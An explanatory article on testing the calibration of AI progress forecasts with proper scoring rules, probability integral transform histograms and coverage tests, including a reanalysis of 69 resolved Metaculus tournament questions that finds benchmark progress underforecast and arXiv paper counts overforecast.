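# Are forecasts of AI progress calibrated? Testing their probability distributions against outcomes

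## What an AI progress forecast says, and what it means for it to be calibrated

A forecast of AI progress is a prediction of what value some measure of AI will have on a future date, or of when AI will reach some milestone. The measure can be the best score on a benchmark (a fixed set of test problems for AI systems), the revenue of AI companies, or the share of work hours in which people use AI. Researchers, online platforms and survey teams have collected many thousands of these forecasts, and most include some indication of uncertainty, such as a range or a probability. When a forecast gives a whole probability distribution for a quantity, economists and statisticians call it a density forecast.

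The best-known forecasts concern artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a system that can do most economically valuable work as well as people can. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the research organization RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) report a median date of 2047 from a large expert survey about a closely related milestone, and central estimates in the 2030s from prediction markets. Nobody can test those dates yet, and Sarma and colleagues count the lack of resolved forecasts among the field's main weaknesses. Only forecasts of smaller things, such as benchmark scores and company revenues for years that have already ended, can be tested so far. Good results on those forecasts would not by themselves show that anyone's AGI dates deserve trust.

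### Four forms of forecast

The fullest form is a curve. On Metaculus, a website where thousands of people forecast public events, a forecaster answers a numeric question with a probability density f over a range of values, plus a probability p_low that the outcome lands below the range and p_high that it lands above. The pieces must add up to one:

p_low + p_high + ∫ f(x) dx = 1

One AI example is how much computing performance a dollar would buy in the best graphics processor. This type of question comes from a tournament that Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker, commissioned from Metaculus in 2019. *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* (Prieto, 2023) later analyzed the results. A probability curve implies a probability for every threshold, so it is the easiest form of forecast to test.

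Surveys usually ask for only part of a probability distribution. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a panel, LEAP, that asks its experts for three quantiles on many questions, the values below which they put 25%, 50% and 75% of the probability. *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, from the Forecasting Research Institute, reports forecasts of how much the top AI companies will be worth per employee in 2026. The median expert gave a 25% chance to $13 million or less and a 25% chance to $21 million or more. These numbers don't describe the tails, the outcomes at either end to which a forecaster gives little probability. An expert whose upper quartile is $21 million would give the same answer whether they thought $30 million was nearly impossible or quite likely.

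A forecast of a yes-or-no event is a single probability. In a survey by the website AI Digest, people estimated the probability that OpenAI would report a model with at least "medium" cybersecurity risk, on the company's own scale, by the end of 2025. The median answer was 60%, according to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*. In prediction markets, the price of a contract serves as the probability. If a contract pays $1 when the event happens and trades at 60 cents, traders read this as a chance of about 60%.

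Forecasts of dates are also probability distributions, with the complication that the event may never happen. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, from the Forecasting Research Institute, reports that in spring 2026 the LEAP experts gave a median probability of 80% that most of the panel would agree, before 2100, that AGI exists. If that happens, their median year is 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Multiplying by 80% to account for the chance that it doesn't happen gives about a 40% chance by 2050 and 60% by 2065, so the experts' even-odds date falls between those years, not in 2050. This calculation is rough, since the medians may come from different people.

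### Resolution and horizon

A question resolves when someone determines its outcome under criteria written in advance, and the details of those criteria can change the outcome. During the AI Digest survey, OpenAI announced that its o3 model had scored 71.7% on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems. *AI 2025 Forecasts* (Binksmith, Dean and Lifland, 2025) did not count the score, because OpenAI gave the model five attempts at each problem and the survey question allowed one. Some questions never resolve, such as the survey's question about the risk that AI models persuade people, because OpenAI removed persuasion from its scale after the question was written. *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues, 2026) puts the historical share of annulled questions on Metaculus at about 8%.

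Recorded outcomes can also change later. Epoch AI first recorded a best score of 66.3% for 2025 on OSWorld, a test of everyday computer use, and later corrected it to 72.6%. Economists face the same problem, since statistical offices revise GDP figures for years.

The horizon is the time between making a forecast and learning the outcome. It was eleven to thirteen months for the AI Digest survey and six months to over six years for the Metaculus tournament. On a platform where people keep updating, the analyst has to choose which forecasts to score, and this choice can make the platform look better or worse on the same questions. Dillon (2021), in *An examination of Metaculus resolved AI predictions*, took the community's forecast a quarter of the way through each question's life, so that the answer was not yet obvious. Prieto took the forecast when the question closed. Metaculus averaged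 the score over the whole period.

### Calibration, sharpness and overconfidence

A forecaster is calibrated if events happen about as often as the stated probabilities imply. About 70% of the events given a 70% chance occur, and about 80% of the 80% intervals contain the outcome. The test for a whole probability distribution uses the probability integral transform (PIT), which is the forecast's cumulative probability at the value that occurred. Over many questions, a calibrated forecaster's PIT values should spread evenly between 0 and 1. Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery (2007), in *Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness*, stress that calibration is a joint property of forecasts and events, so it can't be judged from the forecasts alone. Bosse and colleagues point out that each question yields only one draw, so it takes many questions to tell a good 70% forecast from a bad 60%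 one.

Sharpness is how narrow the distribution is, whatever the outcome. It belongs to the forecast alone.

A forecaster is overconfident when their distributions are too narrow, so outcomes land in the tails too often. Suppose benchmark scores are normally distributed around a forecaster's central forecasts with a standard deviation of 10 points, but the forecaster believes it is 5. Their 80% intervals extend 6.4 points either way and contain only 48% of outcomes. Coverage can also be low because forecasts are biased. If the forecaster has the width right but sets every forecast 10 points too low, the 80% intervals contain 60% of outcomes, and nearly all the rest land above them. This forecaster should raise the forecasts instead of widening the intervals, as an overconfident forecaster should. The two problems can be hard to tell apart with only a handful of outcomes.

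Calibration is also easy to achieve with forecasts that aren't informative. Suppose a weather forecaster gives the same forecast every morning in July, the spread of temperatures from the last thirty Julys. Unless the climate shifts, the forecasts will be calibrated, but no one could use them to tell which days will be hot. The same is true of yes-or-no questions. Bosse and colleagues report that roughly 30% of Metaculus questions resolve "yes", so someone who answered 30% to every question without reading it would be calibrated as long as that share held.

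This is why Gneiting and colleagues propose maximizing sharpness subject to calibration. Calibration comes first because anyone can make a forecast sharper by narrowing its range. Among calibrated forecasters, the one with the narrowest distributions is the most informative. In a related conference paper, *Verifying probabilistic forecasts*, Gneiting, Raftery and colleagues count a method as sharp if its intervals are on average shorter than those of a naive forecast, such as the long-run weather record.

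AI has no record comparable to thirty years of July weather, so the naive forecast has to be cruder. Metaculus uses a flat distribution over the question's range, which is easy to beat when the range is wide. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* makes a tougher comparison, testing people's forecasts against two simple rules, one that assumes no change and one that extends the current trend.

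### Grading forecasts with a score

Scoring rules reward both calibration and sharpness. The useful ones are proper, meaning that forecasters get the best expected score by stating their true beliefs. For all the formulas below, lower scores are better.

The Brier score, which *Proper scoring rules for estimation* (2025) traces to a 1950 paper by Brier, applies to yes-or-no events. With a stated probability p, and an outcome o that equals 1 if the event happens and 0 if not, it is

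Brier = (p − o)²

The Brier score is proper, meaning that forecasters get their best expected score by stating the probability they believe. If someone believes the probability is q and states p, their expected score is q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p², which equals (p − q)² + q(1 − q). Lower scores are better, and the expected score is lowest when p = q. The absolute distance |p − o| between forecast and outcome is not proper, because someone who believes 70% gets the best expected score by stating 100%.

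Honest reporting cannot remove the leftover term, q(1 − q). A calibrated forecaster scores 0.25 on average on coin-flip questions and 0.09 on questions where the right probability is 90%. So a Brier score alone doesn't show whether someone is calibrated, and scores from easy and hard sets of questions aren't comparable. If 30% of the events happen, the person who always answers 30% scores 0.21, which is better than the 0.25 from always answering 50%, without knowing anything about any particular question.

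The log score is the negative logarithm of the probability, or for a curve the density, that the forecaster gave to what happened:

Log score = −ln p(y)

The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) works on the cumulative distribution F, where F(x) is the forecast probability that the outcome will be x or less:

CRPS = ∫ (F(x) − 1{y ≤ x})² dx

Here 1{y ≤ x} equals 1 if the outcome y is at or below x, and 0 otherwise. The expression inside the integral is the Brier score for the yes-or-no question "will the outcome be at most x?", and the integral adds up these scores over every x. When a forecaster puts all the probability on one number, the CRPS is the absolute difference between that number and y.

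Two people might both forecast a benchmark score with a bell curve centered on 60%, one with a standard deviation of 10 points and the other with a standard deviation of 5.

| Actual score | CRPS, wide forecast | CRPS, narrow forecast | Log score, wide forecast | Log score, narrow forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 63% | 2.7 | 1.9 | 3.3 | 2.7 |
| 80% | 14.5 | 17.2 | 5.2 | 10.5 |
| 90% | 24.4 | 27.2 | 7.7 | 20.5 |

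When the outcome is 63%, the narrow forecast wins on both scores, as it should. At 80% it loses on both, but its CRPS is less than a fifth worse, while its log score is twice as bad. At 90% the gap in CRPS has hardly grown, while the gap in log score has more than doubled. Far from the center, the CRPS rises by about one point for each extra point of error, however narrow the forecast was. The log score of a bell curve rises with the square of the error measured in the forecast's standard deviations, so it penalizes a 30-point miss much more if the forecaster claimed to know the answer within 5 points. In this example, the narrow forecaster needs four outcomes at 63% to make up for one at 80% under the CRPS, and ten under the log score.

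The same asymmetry appears with yes-or-no events. If an event happens, having forecast it at 1% instead of 10% raises the Brier score from 0.81 to 0.98 and doubles the log score from 2.3 to 4.6. In a worked example from the documentation of scoringutils, a software package for grading forecasts, overconfident probabilities worsened the average log score by 0.072 relative to the true probabilities, and underconfident ones worsened it by 0.047.

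The choice has already made a difference for AI questions. Metaculus publishes a plain community forecast and a second version that gives more weight to people with good records and then pushes the result toward greater confidence. On numeric AI questions the two were about level under the CRPS, but the plain version did better under the log score. One of the analysts put this down mainly to overconfidence on the worst questions, which the extra push made worse. The same analyst suspected that scores like the log score add noise in practice. That seems right for small sets of questions, where one terrible miss can swamp the average. (Metaculus also flips the sign of its log score, so there a higher number is better and zero means no better than a flat distribution.)

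### Tools from economics

Economists have already dealt with most of this in forecasting inflation and growth. Since it began in 1968, the US Survey of Professional Forecasters has asked respondents for probability distributions, which they give by dividing their probability among ranges of inflation, such as 2 to 3% and 3 to 4%. Central banks also publish density forecasts as fan charts, in which bands of fading color widen into the future around a central path. The Bank of England began doing so in 1996. Decades of forecasts and outcomes gave economists both a reason to develop tests of whole distributions and the data to try them on.

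AI forecasts differ from inflation forecasts mainly in how often the same question repeats. Inflation is reported every quarter under much the same definition, so an economist can test one forecaster on the same quantity many times. Most AI questions resolve only once. For example, 352 people forecast the best OSWorld score for the end of 2025, but all their forecasts were about a single outcome. The next year's question doesn't always continue the series, because benchmarks become too easy for new models and their makers revise them (an update to OSWorld in July 2025 changed most of its tasks). Anyone testing AI forecasts therefore has to pool different questions, and the outcomes of questions from the same year depend on much of the same news.

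### The AI forecasts with known outcomes

Most of the evidence comes from seven collections. They include those already described and the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which subject experts and superforecasters (people who did exceptionally well in earlier forecasting contests) answered questions about AI and other topics. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* announced the newest collection, the follow-up to the AI Digest survey. The Metaculus collections overlap, so adding their counts would overstate the total.

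| Analysis or survey | Who forecast, and when | Form | Outcomes known |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dillon | Metaculus users, up to 2021 | Curves, dates, yes-or-no probabilities | 7 of 41 date questions, 16 numeric, 41 yes-or-no |
| Metaculus | Metaculus users, up to 2023 | Curves, yes-or-no probabilities | 88 numeric or date, 64 yes-or-no |
| Prieto | Metaculus users, in the tournament commissioned in 2019 | Curves | 69 of 111 by June 2023 |
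| Forecasting Research Institute | 169 experts and superforecasters, 2022 | Distributions over values and dates, probabilities | 38 of 172 across all subjects |
| Epoch AI, on the AI Digest survey | 421 respondents, November 2024 to January 2025 | Central values with optional 80% intervals, yes-or-no probabilities | 10 of 11 |
| Murphy and colleagues, on LEAP | 339 experts, plus superforecasters and the public, since June 2025 | Quartiles, dates, probabilities | Mostly open, with many target dates from the end of 2026 to 2040 |
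| AI Futures Project, on the second AI Digest survey | Open to anyone, for the year 2026 | Forecasts of benchmarks, revenues and public opinion | Year-end values not yet due |

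## Checking whole distributions with the probability integral transform

We can test whole distributions from the Metaculus tournament because Prieto published the probability integral transform (PIT) for each of its 69 resolved questions. If forecasters gave a 92% chance to a benchmark score at or below the one that AI systems reached, the PIT is 0.92. When the PITs aren't spread evenly between 0 and 1, the shape of their distribution gives a good idea of how the forecasts were wrong.

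### Why a correct forecast gives uniform PITs

Suppose that F is a forecaster's cumulative distribution for a benchmark score Y, and that the forecast is correct, so the score really is a random draw from F. The PIT is U = F(Y). It is 0.3 or less exactly when the score falls at or below the forecast's 30th percentile, and with a correct forecast this happens 30% of the time. The same argument works for every number u between 0 and 1:

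P(U ≤ u) = P(Y ≤ F⁻¹(u)) = F(F⁻¹(u)) = u

A variable with this property is uniform, meaning that it is equally likely to land anywhere between 0 and 1. The result does not depend on the shape of F, so an analyst can put PIT values for a test score, a count of papers and the price of a graphics card into one histogram. This makes the PIT useful for AI questions, most of which resolve only once.

The result goes back at least to 1952, when Rosenblatt, in *Remarks on a Multivariate Transformation*, proved a version for several quantities. Rosenblatt transformed the first quantity by its own distribution, the second by its distribution given the first, and so on. The transformed quantities are uniform and independent of each other. Dawid (1984), in *Present Position and Potential Developments*, built a theory of statistics around forecasts made in sequence, in which we judge a forecaster only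 by the sequence of forecasts and outcomes. If a forecaster knows how the last question turned out and uses that knowledge correctly, the last PIT does not help predict the next one. A long run of high PITs suggests that the forecaster is slow to learn from past outcomes.

The proof assumes a continuous forecast. If a forecaster gives a 20% chance to one exact value, such as the current record, the cumulative probability jumps by 0.2 at that value and no PIT can land inside the jump. Pion and Vazquez (2025), in *Design-marginal calibration of Gaussian process predictive distributions*, describe the usual fix, which restores uniformity by drawing the PIT at random from within the jump whenever that value occurs. The fix matters for AI benchmarks because a record can easily go unbroken for a year.

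### From a theorem to a routine

Diebold, Gunther and Tay (1998), in *Evaluating Density Forecasts with Applications to Financial Risk Management*, turned the theorem into a procedure for checking forecasts. They noted that no ranking of wrong forecasts will suit everyone, because people use forecasts for different purposes. Someone who needs only the average and someone who worries about extremes can disagree about which of two wrong forecasts is better. But everyone does best with the correct distribution, so they proposed testing whether a forecast is correct. Nobody ever sees the true distribution, even afterwards, but the PIT needs only the forecast and the outcome.

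Their routine is mostly graphical. The analyst draws a histogram of the PITs, with bands showing how much each bar would vary by chance. The analyst then plots the correlation between each PIT and earlier ones, and does the same for the squares, cubes and fourth powers of the PITs' distances from their average. Correlation in the PITs themselves means that the forecaster was slow to follow changes in the level of the series, while correlation in the squares means that the forecaster missed changes in its uncertainty.

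A simulation in the paper shows why the second step is needed. Diebold and colleagues generated 8,000 days of artificial investment returns, with calm and turbulent stretches, and tested several forecasts on the second half. One forecast used the overall distribution of the first half every day. Its histogram was almost perfectly flat, but the correlations revealed a problem, because the forecast was too narrow when markets were turbulent and too wide when they were calm. This forecast lacked information, as the July weather forecaster's did, but here a further test can detect the lack.

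*Evaluating Density Forecasts of Inflation* (Diebold, Tay and Wallis, 1997; published as a book chapter in 1999) applied the routine to inflation forecasts from the US Survey of Professional Forecasters. Respondents generally gave too much probability to inflation coming out far below what they expected. In the later years of the sample they gave too much to large surprises in both directions, so they were underconfident. The surprises also came in runs, with inflation repeatedly higher or repeatedly lower than forecast, which means that respondents took some time to adapt.

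### Reading the histogram

When the forecast is wrong, the height of the histogram has a simple meaning. Let p be the forecast density, P its cumulative distribution and f the true density. Over many outcomes, the histogram's height at u tends to

q(u) = f(P⁻¹(u)) / p(P⁻¹(u))

The density of the transformed values at u is the true density divided by the forecast density, both taken at the value to which the forecaster assigned cumulative probability u. If a histogram bar is twice as tall as it would be for a calibrated forecast, outcomes fell in that range twice as often as the forecaster predicted.

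The three basic shapes follow from this formula. The table uses bell curves with a standard deviation of 5 or 10 points and shows the percentage of PITs that land in each fifth of the scale.

| Forecast | 0 to 0.2 | 0.2 to 0.4 | 0.4 to 0.6 | 0.6 to 0.8 | 0.8 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Half as wide as it should be | 34 | 11 | 10 | 11 | 34 |
| Twice as wide as it should be | 5 | 26 | 39 | 26 | 5 |
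| Right width (10 points), centered 10 points too low | 3 | 7 | 12 | 21 | 56 |

Forecasts that are too narrow give a U-shaped histogram, because outcomes keep landing near the ends of the distribution. Forecasts that are too wide give a hump in the middle. If forecasts are consistently too low, the histogram rises to the right, and if they are consistently too high, it falls. These shapes can also combine. When Diebold and colleagues forecast daily returns on the S&P 500 stock index with a fixed bell curve, they got a bump in the middle and a raised wing on each side, which they called a "butterfly". The shape appears because real returns are close to zero, and also extreme, more often than in a bell curve.

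Pooling forecasts that are wrong in different ways can hide their errors. Suppose half of a set of forecasts are twice as wide as they should be and the rest are half as wide as they should be. Averaging the two rows of the table gives 19, 19, 24, 19 and 19%. An analyst would need hundreds of outcomes to distinguish this from a flat histogram, even though every forecast has the wrong width. Meteorologists had the same problem with ensemble forecasts, in which they run a weather model many times and record where the actual weather ranks among the runs. Hamill (2001), in *Interpretation of rank histograms for verifying ensemble forecasts*, warned that unreliable ensembles can produce a flat histogram of these ranks.

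Hamill also warned that a U-shaped histogram can come from biases that differ from one situation to another, not just from forecasts that are too narrow. If forecasts have the right width but half are centered 10 points too low and half 10 points too high, their PITs divide into 30, 14, 12, 14 and 30%, which looks just like overconfidence. Widening every forecast would flatten the histogram, but the correct remedy is to shift the low half up and the high half down.

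Splitting the forecasts into groups and testing each group guards against both problems. Valentin (2026), in *Recipes for Calibration Checks in Safety-Critical Applications*, recommends grouping them by the forecaster's stated uncertainty. A system that is overconfident when its stated uncertainty is low and underconfident otherwise can pass a pooled test. Valentin considers this the most dangerous case because the system is unreliable exactly when its forecasts express little uncertainty. The drawback of splitting is that each group has fewer outcomes.

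### Three tests of uniformity

The chi-square test works on the histogram. With N outcomes and K equal bins, each bin should hold about N/K of them, and the statistic adds up the squared gaps:

χ² = Σ (nₖ − N/K)² / (N/K)

where nₖ is the number in bin k. The analyst compares the result with a chi-square distribution with K − 1 degrees of freedom to get a p-value, the probability of a histogram at least this uneven if the PITs really were uniform and independent. The test takes no notice of the order of the bins, so a smooth slope and a random scatter of tall and short bars can get the same p-value. The result also depends on how many bins the analyst chooses.

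The Kolmogorov-Smirnov (KS) test does without bins. For every u between 0 and 1 it compares the share of PITs at or below u with u itself, and the statistic D is the largest gap. Valentin gives an approximate threshold for rejecting uniformity at significance level α:

c = √( ln(2/α) / (2N) )

At the 5% level, the KS threshold is 0.136 for 100 outcomes and 0.071 for 365. For 69 outcomes it is 0.163, so the test rejects only if the share of PITs below some point is off by more than 16 percentage points. That is reasonable near the middle of the scale but very loose near the ends, where the share varies less by chance. The standard deviation is 6 points for the share of PITs below 0.5 but only 2.6 for the share below 0.05. So if 15% of outcomes fall in the lowest 5% of a forecaster's distributions, three times the expected share, the KS test won't reject for that reason alone.

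Berkowitz (2001), in *Testing Density Forecasts, With Applications to Risk Management*, proposed a test that does give weight to the ends. It converts each PIT into a normal score, the point on a standard bell curve with that much probability below it. A PIT of 0.5 becomes 0, 0.9 becomes 1.28 and 0.99 becomes 2.33. If the PITs are uniform and independent, the normal scores are independent draws from a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1. The test then fits a mean, a variance and a correlation between successive scores, and measures how much better the data fit with these three numbers free than with them fixed at 0, 1 and 0:

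LR = 2 [ln L(fitted values) − ln L(0, 1, 0)]

where L is the likelihood. The fitted numbers are easy to interpret. A mean above 0 indicates that forecasts were too low, and a variance above 1 indicates that they were too narrow.

The Berkowitz test checks only those three numbers, so scores can pass it without following a bell curve. Ghalanos's *BerkowitzTest* documents a program that runs the test and, for this reason, adds a separate check of normality. The program can also restrict the test to one tail. A more awkward problem for AI forecasts is that a PIT of exactly 0 becomes a normal score of minus infinity.

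All three tests can reject without showing what is wrong, especially the chi-square and KS tests. For this reason, Diebold and colleagues thought the KS test would be of little value on its own and wanted it only as a supplement to the graphs. The p-values are also valid only if the outcomes are independent. Hamill asks that weather observations be far enough apart in time and space to meet this condition, but AI questions from one tournament have no such separation.

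### The tournament's 69 questions

The tournament's forecasts date from 2020 and 2021, and the outcomes run to February 2023, less than three months after the release of ChatGPT. The results show what the method can do with AI questions, but they describe only how one crowd did at that time. Each forecast is Metaculus's weighted, more confident version of the crowd's forecast, taken when the question closed. The outcomes came four months to two years later.

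The questions fall into four categories: AI benchmark scores, counts of new AI papers on the preprint server arXiv, computing power, and economic indicators such as technology companies' stock prices. Prieto reversed the PIT on questions where a lower number means faster progress, such as those about perplexity (a measure of how badly a language model predicts text). A high PIT therefore always means progress was faster than forecast.

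The table groups the PITs into ten equal-width bins. We calculated these counts, and all test results below not credited to Prieto, from his spreadsheet. The spreadsheet rounds PITs to whole percentages, so a value on the border of two bins could belong in either.

| PIT | All | Benchmarks | Paper counts | Computing | Economic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–9% (much slower than forecast) | 14 | 3 | 6 | 3 | 2 |
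| 10–19% | 6 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| 20–29% | 8 | 1 | 3 | 4 | 0 |
| 30–39% | 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| 40–49% | 7 | 2 | 3 | 0 | 2 |
| 50–59% | 10 | 6 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 60–69% | 4 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| 70–79% | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 80–89% | 6 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 90–100% (much faster than forecast) | 8 | 8 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 69 | 32 | 17 | 10 | 10 |

If the PITs were uniform, each tenth would hold about 7 of the 69, and any given tenth would hold between 3 and 12 about 95% of the time. Only the lowest tenth is outside that range. A chi-square test on the tenths gives a p-value of 0.09 (statistic 14.9, 9 degrees of freedom). The p-value is 0.11 with fifths and 0.30 with quarters. Prieto ran a KS test on all 69 questions and couldn't reject uniformity at the 5% level. The spreadsheet gives D = 0.13, below the threshold of 0.163, and a p-value of about 0.16.

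The same PITs show how often the outcome fell inside the central intervals of the forecast. The central 80% of a distribution runs from its 10th to its 90th percentile, so it contains the outcome when the PIT is between 0.1 and 0.9. It contained the outcome on 47 of the 69 questions, or 68%. The central 90% contained 54 outcomes, or 78%, including one right on the border, and the central 50% contained 29, or 42%.

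Prieto's spreadsheet also labels the quarter of the forecast in which each outcome fell, and by those labels the central 50% held 31 outcomes. The labels are inconsistent with the PITs on six questions. One of them asked for the best perplexity on WikiText-103, a language modeling benchmark, in June 2021. Half of the forecast's probability lay between 15.72 and 15.77, and the outcome was 15.79, outside that range, yet the spreadsheet gives a PIT of 50%. This is probably because the forecast was so narrow that its PIT depends on how the analyst reads the curve. The difference of two questions in 69 isn't important, but these PITs are best treated as approximate.

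Three of the five PITs of zero are a bigger problem. Two are for the best score on *Montezuma's Revenge*, an old video game that is hard for AI systems, and one is for WikiSQL, a test of turning plain questions into database queries. In all three cases, the outcome was the lowest value Metaculus allowed. The record on the game was 43,791 points at both dates. A continuous distribution that starts at this value gives it a PIT of zero, even if the forecaster thought it quite likely that the record wouldn't improve. The forecast for January 2022 was concentrated near the bottom of the range and had the best log score of all 69.

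Without these three questions, the lowest tenth holds 11 of 66 outcomes, which is within the range expected by chance. The chi-square statistic falls to 10.4, and the p-value rises from 0.09 to 0.32. Coverage rises slightly, to 71% for the central 80% and 82% for the central 90%. But dropping the questions probably favors the forecasters too much, because all three outcomes were also below the forecast's 25th percentile. Even with the random draw that Pion and Vazquez describe, the PITs for these outcomes would probably fall in the lowest quarter of the scale. The limited evidence that the pooled forecasts were too narrow therefore depends a good deal on how we treat three questions on which nothing happened.

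The other two zeros are real misses, both on how much graphics performance a dollar would buy. For January 2022, the forecast put half its probability between 64 and 74 points per dollar on a standard speed test, and the outcome was 23. Prieto blames the rise in graphics card prices after the pandemic, which he attributes to supply disruptions and cryptocurrency mining.

These two questions also decide the result of the Berkowitz test. Without the five PITs that round to 0%, the normal scores of the remaining 64 questions have a mean of −0.11 and a variance of 1.12. A test of the mean and variance gives a p-value of 0.54, so it doesn't reject calibration. But a PIT that rounds to 0% could be 0.4% or far smaller. Putting both graphics card questions back at 0.4% gives a p-value of 0.11, and putting them back at 0.01% gives about 0.01. A single price spike, counted at two dates, could therefore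 determine whether the test rejects calibration. With so few questions, the result of a test that gives weight to the ends of the distribution depends mostly on one or two events.

### Opposite errors in the same histogram

The split by category matters more than these pooled results. Of the 32 benchmark questions, 16 had PITs above 75% and 8 had PITs above 90%, where a calibrated forecaster would expect 8 and about 3. All the PITs above 70% in the tournament came from benchmark questions. None of the 17 paper counts had a PIT above 53%, and 15 were below 50%. Apart from the three boundary cases, every outcome in the lowest tenth came from papers, computing or the economy.

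So AI systems improved on benchmarks faster than the crowd expected, and researchers published fewer papers than it expected. In the pooled histogram, the benchmarks fill the right side and the other categories fill the left. The KS test doesn't reject uniformity for the 69 questions together, but it does for the benchmarks alone (p about 0.01) and for the paper counts alone (p about 0.001). Prieto reached the same conclusion by comparing average PITs. The 95% confidence interval of the average for benchmarks didn't overlap the intervals for papers or computing, and overlapped the one for economic indicators only slightly. In a regression, all three of these categories differed from benchmarks with p-values below 0.01.

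These results illustrate Hamill's warning about the U shape. Taken together, the forecasts look somewhat too narrow, but within the categories, most of the problem is that they were too low for benchmarks and too high for paper counts. Excluding the boundary cases, the normal scores have a mean of 0.65 for the benchmark questions and −0.96 for the paper counts. The standard deviation around each mean is only about 0.8, less than the 1.0 expected of a calibrated forecaster. The widths would have been adequate if every benchmark forecast had been about two thirds of its own standard deviation higher and every paper forecast about one standard deviation lower.

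It's hard to tell, however, whether forecasters habitually forecast too high or failed to allow for a single surprise. The tournament asked about the same quantities at two or three dates, so one unexpected slowdown in publishing would produce many low PITs. A puzzle in Dawid's *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian* concerns a forecaster who finds that 80% of a great many outcomes exceeded his medians. That would be nearly impossible if the quantities were unrelated, and one lesson drawn from the puzzle is that he should not have treated them as unrelated.

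Some of the errors seem to have arisen because forecasters expected current records to stand. In early 2021 the crowd forecast the best score that June on COCO, a test of finding objects in images. Half of its probability lay between 57.3 and 57.6, close to the record at the time. About a month after the question closed, a new paper raised the record to 58.7, for a PIT of 97%. Prieto saw nothing unusual in this jump, given the trend over several years, and couldn't find a reason for the crowd's confidence that nothing would change. He noticed the same pattern on PASCAL-Context, another image test, where the crowd seems to have anchored on the current record as months passed without news. On a language modeling question, the weighted forecast had a very narrow peak at the latest result, while the plain community forecast was more spread out. The forecasters with the best track records seem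 to have been the most confident in the mistaken view that nothing would change.

The crowd made roughly the opposite mistake on paper counts, which it overestimated. The middle half of its distribution for natural language processing papers posted in the year to January 2022 ran from 9,100 to 10,100, but researchers posted 8,066. Prieto attributes this to forecasters expecting exponential growth to continue in a year when growth was weak.

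If anchoring on the current record was the main error with benchmarks, it should have mattered most on questions with little time to run, and the PITs fit this. Among the 21 benchmark questions that closed about a year or less before the outcome, 12 had PITs above 75%. Among the 11 that closed almost two years before, only 4 did, and the average PIT for all 11 was 47%. The groups are small, and Prieto found that log scores didn't change with the horizon. Still, the pooled benchmark result doesn't show that the crowd underestimated progress at every horizon.

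Prieto is careful about reading the pattern as AI improving quickly on well-defined tests while its effects on the wider world lagged behind. Several of the computing questions concerned the world's 500 fastest supercomputers, which mostly run scientific simulations, and paper counts over six months may depend more on conference deadlines than on growth in research. Prieto also writes that when a forecast was too optimistic, the outcome was more likely to fall below the 10th percentile than between the 10th and the 50th, but in his spreadsheet, 14 outcomes fell below the 10th percentile and 24 fell between the 10th and the 50th.

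Diebold and colleagues showed that a histogram of PITs can also help correct later forecasts. The analyst multiplies the new forecast density by the height of the old histogram at each point, which shifts probability toward the parts of the distribution where past outcomes landed too often. Applied to the pooled tournament, this would have added probability at both ends of every forecast, especially the low end. Benchmark forecasts would then have given more probability to slow progress, when they should have given less. Separate histograms for each category would avoid that mistake, but the correction for paper counts would then be based on 17 outcomes, and Diebold and colleagues warn that with small samples the "improved" forecast may be worse than the original.

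## Checking intervals: how often the outcome falls inside

Few AI surveys collect the full probability distributions that a PIT histogram requires. Most ask for two or three quantiles, such as the ends of an 80% interval, or a median and two quartiles. The simplest test of such answers compares interval coverage, the share of outcomes that fall inside the stated intervals, with the probability assigned to those intervals. With AI surveys, it is easy to count the wrong thing when calculating coverage.

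### Hits, misses and chance

With N independent outcomes and calibrated intervals that promise a coverage of c, the observed share varies by chance with a standard error of

SE = √( c(1 − c) / N )

For 80% intervals, the standard error of coverage is 15 percentage points with 7 outcomes, 5 points with 69 and 4 points with 100. The Metaculus tournament's 80% intervals contained 68% of outcomes, about two and a half standard errors below 80%.

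Christoffersen (1998), in *Evaluating Interval Forecasts*, turned this comparison into a likelihood ratio test. With n₁ outcomes inside, n₀ outside and an observed share ĉ = n₁/N, the statistic is

LR = 2 [ n₁ ln(ĉ/c) + n₀ ln((1 − ĉ)/(1 − c)) ]

and the analyst compares it with a chi-square distribution with one degree of freedom. For the tournament it is 5.4, with a p-value of 0.02. So the coverage test rejects calibration, although the chi-square test on tenths and the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test did not. It is better at detecting narrow forecasts because it ignores every other kind of error. But without the three questions on which the outcome was the lowest value Metaculus allowed, the statistic falls to 2.9 and the p-value rises to 0.09. Both p-values are also too low, since the tournament asked about the same quantities at several dates.

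A forecaster can have the right coverage and still be systematically wrong. Allen, Burnello and Ziegel (2025), in *Assessing the conditional calibration of interval forecasts*, point out that an 80% interval running from the 10th to the 90th percentile implies that 10% of outcomes will fall below it and 10% above. If a forecaster's misses are all on one side, both predictions are wrong, even if the misses total 20%.

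Christoffersen was mainly concerned with forecasts that ignore the difference between calm and turbulent markets, a weakness that Diebold and colleagues built into their simulation. If an 80% interval contains 95% of returns on calm days and 65% on turbulent ones, and half the days are calm, it contains 80% of returns on average, so its unconditional coverage is correct. Conditional coverage is stricter and requires an 80% chance of the return falling inside the interval, given what the forecaster knew at the time. If a forecaster meets this standard, misses don't cluster, so Christoffersen's second test checks whether a miss is more likely right after another miss. A third test combines the first two.

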